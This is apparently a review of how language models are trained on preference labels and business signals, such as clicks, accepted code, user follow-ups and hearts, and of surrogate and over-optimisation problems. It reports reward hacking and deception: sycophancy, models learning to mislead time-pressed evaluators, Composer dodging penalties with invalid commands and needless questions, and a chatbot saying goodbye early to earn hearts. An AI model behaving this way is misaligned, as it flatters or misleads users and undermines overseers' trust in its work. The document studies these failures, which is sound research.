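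Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in terms of 23 features, then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, although truthfulness helped too. Training can amplify even a six-point effect. A 56% preference is a score gap of 0.24, and under the ideal solution with β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 11.

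In another test, crowdworkers saw 266 misconceptions and chose between a flattering reply that endorsed the misconception and a reply that explained the mistake. The test was hard because the flattering reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. For the most plausible misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 chose the flattering reply 45% of the time.

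### Errors that take time to find

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators who were short of time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, and the readers misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers, not far from guessing. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run, and they misjudged 31% of the programs.

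Those figures are for models before reinforcement learning. After it, the models were hardly more accurate, but people believed them more often. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one trained on votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators accepted more errors even though they spent no less time checking. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

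Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in that paper's training. The reward models for the story task never received the story, and the language model received an extract too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Neither could learn to favour correct answers, so the language model could raise its reward only by sounding more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and supplied the whole story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

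The retest of Wen and colleagues' experiment covered one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Even so, the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It is still good evidence that hurried people miss errors, because the evaluators were already making many mistakes before the disputed training began.

### What newer studies find

The agreement bias looks smaller and less uniform in recent work. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of human choices. Crowdworkers labeled HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. The Arena data come from visitors to its website, and the Community Alignment data come from annotators in five countries. An AI judge assessed whether the user's claims were valid and how much each response agreed with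 them. In tests, it matched people's verdicts about 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable response minus the share won by the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable response won | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable response won | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
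| Gap | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or personal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the crowdworkers and Arena's voters each chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, and the five-country panel chose it 52% of the time. Much of this preference is harmless, since a good assistant should agree with a user who is right. The groups differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, the crowdworkers favoured it only slightly, and the panel did not favour it at all.

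The newer panel has leanings too. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a small neural network to break down the differences between responses into features that people can understand, then estimated how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred over another of equal length. In Community Alignment, being optimistic and leaving out criticism raised that chance by 12 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, which fits what Hosking and colleagues found about confidence.

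Length and layout still matter too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people rated in late 2023 for PRISM, a dataset designed to cover many countries and backgrounds. The ratings were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the language of refusal as to text measures of the qualities the survey had asked about, such as factual accuracy and creativity. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

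Annotators who prefer a longer answer may be right, because the extra words may contain something useful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate style from substance by having a language model add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers while changing as little else as possible. Across the five traits, the average correlation between the added trait and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. The model had apparently learned to reward traits that often accompany good answers, even when people did not prefer them. Annotators can therefore judge most pairs correctly and still produce data that train a reward model to favor these traits for their own sake.

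### Whose preferences the labels record

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so even perfect labels would record what the researchers want rather than what users want. Careful management could make this worse. Lambert describes buyers who, in the early batches of a contract, reject labels that depart from the instructions. The remaining annotators will then agree with one another more, but perhaps only because they have learned the buyer's taste.

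Annotators also have to guess what a stranger meant, and a study of a similar task suggests this is hard. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside annotators' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One solution is to let the person who wrote the prompt judge the responses, as PRISM and Community Alignment did, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). That person knows what they wanted, but any flattery in the responses is also directed at them. Lambert lists the choice between the prompt's writer and a separate judge as an open question. A separate judge makes long conversations impractical, because the person chatting would have to wait for the verdict before each new turn.

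Preferences differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes improved a response's chances on Arena and Reddit but hurt them in HH-RLHF. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that Arena's votes do not favour polite models, although the other datasets it examines do. The largest effect in the Arena data was that refusing lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 31 percentage points, often when the other response was unsafe, whereas in HH-RLHF engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Meta's reward model for hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering the training data hardly helped. In these cases the guideline's author was protecting people from responses that some users would have voted for.

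None of this directly measures the gap between annotators and users, because the two groups judged different responses to different prompts. Han and colleagues assume the gap exists and do not have both groups judge the same responses. Their data suggest that the two groups' preferences overlap a good deal, since hearts tended to go together with the helpfulness that annotators had rewarded and conflicted mainly with safety.

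Agreement between paid annotators and users could be tested directly and fairly cheaply. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes how ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Paid annotators could judge 2,000 of the same pairs for about $9,400 at the trained annotator's price, enough to measure agreement to within about two percentage points. Agreement would fall well short of 100% even if the two groups had identical tastes, because users have no duty to choose carefully and people do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their judgements after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time.

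Less is known about how annotators' native language affects their labels. Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, as did Wen and colleagues for the story task. Tastes also vary within a panel. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers in paragraphs did much worse overall than answers in bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model trained on everyone's labels will favor the wrong layout for that minority most of the time.

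### What the remedies gain and cost

The easiest remedy is to control for length. A developer estimates how much extra length raises a response's score and subtracts that amount. Suppose A is 200 words longer than B and wins 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41. If every 100 extra words generally add 0.15, length accounts for 0.30 of the gap. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%. However, this correction also subtracts the value of useful detail. Developers can also control for length when they use business signals. Meta made sure that its reward model for hearts depended little on length, and the chatbot's answers then changed in length by 2% or less.

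Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added rewritten pairs to the training data, with the padded or flattering version labelled as worse. Afterwards the reward model disagreed with the majority of human judges 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%, and its overall score on RewardBench did not fall. Their human check used three judgements on each of 500 pairs, which would cost about $7,000 at the trained annotator's price. The check matters because some suspect traits are not faults, and people agreed with the reward models' preference for lists about 85% of the time.

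Written criteria, or rubrics, are less dependable. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers a separate question about each type of error and included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement less true. A poor first impression evidently influenced their other ratings.

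A rubric can even introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward a small model according to rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played down those values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

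Giving the judge more time and better information probably helps more. Reading Wen and colleagues' average story in full takes an annotator 15 minutes instead of three, which raises the price of a label from about $2.30 to $11.70. Chandna and colleagues' results suggest how much the full story helps, though their judge was a reward model rather than a person. After training, its accuracy was close to guessing without the full story and reached 72% with it. Judges can still miss errors when they have tools, however. Wen and colleagues' students could run the programs, but in a pilot study they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and wrong programs often passed such tests.

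Specialists know more, but at $75 a label they are by far the most expensive choice, and they disagree most on the hardest items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts who classified texts, a related task, agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that were clear-cut for AI models and 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed. A buyer can limit the expense by sending specialists only the pairs where the choice depends on a fact or a calculation.

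Community Alignment may have the smallest agreement gap because its panel is more representative. Another possible reason is that all of its responses came from one model instructed to express diverse values, whereas Arena usually compares two different models. A test set of 2,000 labels costs about $9,400, or $47,000 if it is repeated in five countries. Adjusting to each individual gains little at first. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of everyone's choices together. However, the typical participant had held only six conversations, which is little to learn from.

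Reversing bad labels can greatly improve a reward model. Movva and colleagues identified Arena votes that favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal and reversed 1,000 of them. The reward model's accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not suffer. Paying trained annotators to confirm each reversal would add about $4,700 to the cost.

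A developer can justify reversing a label only if it knows what the label was meant to record. With paid labels it does, because it wrote the instructions. It can also have the same pairs judged again under a different guideline, with a longer time limit or by other people, and see what changes. That is more reliable than asking annotators for their reasons, which in Chen and colleagues' data reflected how people perceived a response more than its measurable features. A company can redesign the heart button, but it cannot tell users what a heart should mean or make them check an answer before giving it a heart. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is harder to interpret because users define it rather than researchers, which is also why they wanted to use it.

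## How close the signal is to the goal

The case for business signals is strongest when they measure almost exactly the result a company wants, since paid annotators can only give an opinion of a response. The case gets weaker as more steps come between the recorded behaviour and the goal, from clicks on an advertisement to return visits a month later.

### Clicks on advertisements

Meta offers advertisers on Facebook a language model that rewrites the text of their ads. An advertiser enters a text, sees suggested variations and chooses up to five versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of this model, AdLlama, on clicks.

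The training data came from advertisers who had used an older tool to run several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues kept texts with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs that differed only in the body text. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as the winner. The same number of labels from trained annotators, at $4.69 each, would cost about $33 million. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to predict the winners, then used its scores for reinforcement learning. They added the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and a second penalty for length, because the ad-writing model tended to write longer and longer ads.

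Click rates are noisy even after 2,000 views. Suppose 3.1% of people click on one text and 3.41%, or a tenth more, click on another. With 2,000 views each, the worse text will come out ahead about 29% of the time, an error rate no better than that of many paid labels. With 20,000 views each, this happens only 4% of the time. The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, but with as much noise as in the 2,000-view example, even a perfect model would be right only 71% of the time.

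Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model that imitated ads that contractors and a larger language model had rewritten. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be small. Advertisers with AdLlama also ran 18.5% more variations, although they did not create more ads, which suggests that they preferred what it wrote. Some of the extra clicks may come from those variations, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that do best and had more to choose from.

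Ads suit this method unusually well. The reward model was trained on pairs of texts that shared an image and an audience, so a more attractive picture could not explain why one text did better. The comparison avoided most of the biases that Meta found in its chatbot signals, though it was not quite an experiment, because the delivery system decides who sees which version. Thousands of people saw each text, and the advertisers had chosen the goal. The test counted only ads meant to produce an immediate response, such as a click or a purchase, and a click may not benefit the reader.

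The result does not show that clicks are a better reward than preference labels, because Meta had not trained the comparison model on such labels. Clicks were also a proxy for purchases, which Jiang and colleagues found too rare to use. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, a text with 2,000 views gets about 62 clicks but only one purchase. After a certain number of training steps, the reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Meta therefore still needed a small set of human preference labels, along with a second reward model trained on different data, to decide which version of the model to keep.

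### Accepted code

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit while they type. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains the model on these decisions.

Nearly every suggestion leaves a record, so there is much less selection bias than with hearts or thumbs-ups. But the record can be wrong. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not accept it within ten seconds, even if they are still reading it.

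Cursor gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. Otherwise the model could get as much reward for closing a bracket as for writing a whole function.

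This system needs no reward model, because users supply enough rewards themselves. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect data for the next training step, during which Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests. The data must come from the current model, because the training method estimates how changing that model's choices would change its reward, and an older model's choices would distort the estimate. A bad suggestion also does little harm, because a programmer can ignore it at a glance.

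The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and the number of rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54.

Users may accept a suggestion and later remove it. Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer in which the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the improvement. In addition to these user signals, Cursor runs each retrained model through a set of coding tests before release.

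Training on user behaviour also exposed two loopholes in Composer's reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so these commands never received a negative reward. Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor closed the loophole by counting them as failures. The second loophole was that part of the reward depended on edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, and Cursor changed the reward to stabilise it.

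Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when dealing with real users than in a simulation, because users want to get their work done. That is plausible, but Cursor found the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

### What users write next

A chatbot rarely gets feedback as clear as a keypress, but the user's next message may provide it. For example, a user who writes "I said yes or no only" has explained exactly what was wrong with the previous response. Researchers study such messages mostly in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access.

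It is hard to say how often these messages contain feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had an AI model sort WildChat messages and found that 26.5% of them, or 36% of those after the opening request, were new attempts at a request that included some kind of feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a different model and stricter categories, and counted only 17% of follow-ups as negative and 82% as neutral. Both papers found that only about 1% of messages contained praise.

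In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether users' complaints are useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the original conversations, write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint. In one version it was given the complaint along with the request, and in the other only the request. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers. GPT-4 graded the fine-tuned models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and to 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat conversations.

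| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users leave unsaid may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a better model, since training on that model's answers to random requests worked almost as well on MT-Bench and much better on WildBench.

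Some of the noise probably came from the AI classifier used to detect complaints. Liu and colleagues compared its results with their own reading of 108 whole conversations. The classifier found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Users' reactions could also mislead. In one of the datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

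In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is good and the evaluation is at fault. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge that saw just the original request preferred that revision only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

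These figures are less reliable than they look, because another AI model was used to judge whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its judgments matched people's only slightly better than chance. They matched well on artificial errors, where the pattern was similar. The reply also fits only some of Liu and colleagues' results. A blind spot in the judge could explain why their reward model scored the answer written without the complaint higher 81% of the time when it was given only the request. It explains the drop on WildBench less well, since there the judge graded answers to new questions.

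A more basic difficulty is that a complaint may describe only what one person wanted. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not a bad answer for everyone else. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, an AI model classified only 48% of the complaints as reasons to change the answer for all users. The rest may help adapt a chatbot to one person, but they should not count toward a general reward.

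Filtering the training data makes a large difference. Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. They kept a rewrite only if an existing reward model scored it above the original and it passed a second quality filter. An AI judge's overall rating of the trained model rose by 23.4 points with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. Ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model's to the original model's 72.6% of the time.

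But the complaints account for only part of this gain. Training on filtered rewrites made without the complaint or the original answer raised the rating from 32.5 to 46.3, and using the complaint raised it to 52.0. On two standard tests of instruction following, using the complaint added about one point or less. The filter also relied on a reward model trained on preference pairs, so the result supports combining the two sources more than replacing labels.

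Peng and colleagues used users' follow-up messages instead of preference pairs to train a reward model. An AI model rated each follow-up by how satisfied the user seemed, on a scale from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. After dropping the unclear cases, Peng and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the rating on the remaining 186,000 examples. It predicted human preferences on one benchmark 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% to 64.6% for eight conventional reward models. On a test designed to penalise favouring style over accuracy, it scored 69.7%, while the best conventional model scored 62.8%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the value of the signals, because the reward model started from a newer language model than most of the others did.

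A few bad records can seriously damage a reward model. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of their data, and corrected them. Without the corrections, a smaller version of their reward model recognised a proper refusal as the better answer only 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%. Removing this bias required judging which refusals were right.

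In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compute a reward without sorting messages. Their method compares the probability the model gave each word with the probability it would have given if it had known the user's next message. The reward for each word is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If knowing that the user will complain about length lowers a word's probability from 50% to 5%, the reward is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the user just changes the subject, the two probabilities are about equal and the reward is close to zero.

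Training on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for feedback modestly raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7% but lowered the score for maths and coding from 14.0 to 13.4. The method avoids much of the noise from irrelevant messages but not the bias from unfair ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could reward evasive or rule-breaking answers and steer the model towards them.

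### Long conversations and return visits

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company was early in using people's ordinary behaviour as a reward for a language model. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after a response, accept the response without asking for a new one, or do both. The chatbot generated four responses each time, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

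A 30-day experiment compared the three reward models with no reward model, using separate groups of new users. The table shows the percentage changes.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new response | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6 | −8.7 | +12.1 |
| The user accepts the response | +3.6 | −7.9 | +24.7 |
| Both | +16.8 | −8.2 | +30.3 |

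The reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Rewarding accepted responses barely lengthened conversations but brought back twice as many extra users (24.7 compared with 12.1). The margins of error on these retention figures were about 4.5 points each, so the difference is probably not due to chance, though it could be much smaller. This is probably because people continue a conversation for many reasons, including that the chatbot hasn't given them what they asked for, while a request for a new response is a direct complaint about the last one.

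Conversation length also depended on things other than the text. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to responses, conversations became 3% shorter. Retention is itself only a proxy, and *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper about Chai's chatbots, acknowledges that it may not match the real goal. The paper also uses the average time each visitor spends on the app, which has the same weakness.

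### The surrogate problem

Statisticians call a short-term measure that predicts a later outcome a surrogate. A surrogate can predict the outcome very well and still be a poor target, because something unrelated to the product may drive both. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions.

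Suppose that 60% of users with long sessions return the next month, compared with 40% of users with short sessions, only because those with long sessions have more free time. A new model then leads 10% of all users to switch from short sessions to long ones. Retention stays the same because nobody has gained any free time, although the correlation would predict a rise of two percentage points.

A change can improve the signal but worsen the outcome, which is known as the surrogate paradox. For example, a company that uses session length as a signal for retention might have 800 loyal users, 95% of whom return, and 200 wavering users, 50% of whom return. A change makes the loyal users stay ten minutes longer per session but annoys the wavering users, who leave five minutes earlier. Average session length rises by seven minutes. If the wavering users' return rate falls to 40% and the loyal users'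 rate stays the same, total retention falls from 86% to 84%.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states a strict condition for a good surrogate. Once we know the short-term measure, also knowing which version of the product a user received must not help us predict the long-term outcome. The product may therefore affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Chai's conversation length clearly fails this condition. If retention had risen in proportion to length, at the same ratio as for the first reward model, the second model would have raised retention by about 2%, but it raised retention by almost 25%.

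*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the study of those tests, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), mainly compared the same measure at two dates, which is easier than predicting retention from clicks. It also names novelty, fatigue and clickbait as reasons why short-term and long-term effects can differ.

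The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, which is what training a language model changes. Facebook once turned off some of its protections against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often. A company that treated the extra searches as a sign of interest would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and a company that treats extra messages to its chatbot the same way could make the same mistake.

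One safeguard is to choose signals by their record in past experiments rather than by their correlation across users. If changes that raised a signal usually raised retention later, the signal is a better candidate for a reward. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) develops a way to combine several signals on this basis. But if one group in a test happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its clicks and its retention will look high, so the two measures can seem to move together across many experiments even when the product changes had no effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple remedy, which is to randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves and measure the effect on the signal in one half and on retention in the other, so that the chance differences are unrelated.

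This needs many long experiments, at least one for each signal in the combination, and few companies have run enough. A company that retrains its model every few hours can instead keep a small group of users on an old model for months and compare them with everyone else. That shows whether the changes helped overall, but not which ones did.

A signal that has predicted the goal well in the past can stop predicting it once a company starts to aim for the signal. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform whose past tests showed that users who were active on day 7 were more likely to be active on day 60. The platform could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. But the notification would change only the day people open the product, whereas the earlier tests had changed how much they liked it.

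## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the signal

People at a platform may have to think up a trick such as the weekly notification to raise a signal, but reinforcement learning can find tricks that nobody thought of because it tries huge numbers of responses. If a response can earn a high reward without serving the user, training will tend to find it. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the proxy keeps rising while performance on the goal it stands for falls.

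### Ranking models and training them

The scores from the reward model that Meta trained on hearts closely tracked the change in hearts across ten earlier models, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues had not trained any of those ten to earn hearts, so the models had no special tendency to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the mistakes hardly affected the ranking. Training on the scores creates that tendency, because it favours responses whose scores are too high.

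An invented example shows how an almost perfect proxy can fail. Suppose response quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals the quality in all but one response in a thousand. That response contains a trick, such as a warm farewell in mid-conversation, and has a quality of −2 but a score of 5. Across all responses, the correlation between score and quality is 0.98. A developer then has the model write several responses to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

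| Responses to choose from | Chance that one contains the trick | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

Quality improves as the developer chooses from more responses, up to about 90, and then falls, even though the scoring stays the same. Meta chose the best of only four responses at a time during training, but repeated this over about 10,000 steps, each starting from a model already trained towards higher scores.

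Quality falls when the highest scores go to responses that are bad in a particular way. Random errors that followed a normal curve and were unrelated to quality would, on their own, only slow the improvement that comes from choosing among more responses.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall. They used one fixed reward model in place of people's true preferences, trained other reward models on its choices, and then optimised responses against those. The fixed model's score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell.

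Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. K limits how selective the trained model can be. M limits the gain because comparisons carry no information about responses that nobody compared. With σ at 1 and p at 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2, and a KL divergence above 8.7 cannot raise that limit. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the limit is 5.2.

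They tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for the true reward and much smaller models, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, as proxies. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest true reward grew roughly as predicted, with the square root of the logarithm of M, even when a third of the labels were wrong.

Each tenfold increase in data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence, which limits the main advantage of business signals, their quantity. The test also favoured large datasets, since its labels had random errors but no bias.

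Performance on the real goal can also start falling almost as soon as training begins. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on a proxy for good legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only four wrong answers into correct ones. The answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

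### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts.

| | No reward for hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
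| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 95% confidence interval for the larger gain is 187 to 374 extra hearts per million prompts, so there is little doubt that it was real. Han and colleagues report losses in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. If the score gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators would choose the new versions' answers over the ordinary model's answers 48% and 44% of the time.

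The reward model predicted hearts well. Its average prediction rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, and users did give more hearts. But hearts were a poor measure of what users needed. The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary model.

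The clearest fault was that the heavily trained version learned to say goodbye before users had finished the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time.

Farewells explain little of the gain, however. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the 28% gain probably came from the warmer tone, which many users may have liked.

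The reward could also improve little besides tone. Because it was a poor measure of factual accuracy, a warm answer with a mistake could score higher than a plain correct one unless the helpfulness reward outweighed the difference. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, even after controlling for first-day use. But that is a correlation across users, so hearts have the same weakness as other surrogates.

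### Version 12

Version 12 of the chat system in *CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta released in November 2024, had a different problem. Its reward rose, but users did not respond to the change.

Before each release, Meta measured a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which its preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. For version 12 the win rate was 70.7% on prompts from real users, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Meta then ran a week-long A/B test that measured breadth, the share of days on which the average user was active, and depth, the total activity of those who used the product at all. Breadth barely changed (0.05%), and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%).

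According to Meta, training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the preference model scored unreliably. The low win rate on internal prompts fits this explanation, since a real improvement should have raised that rate too.

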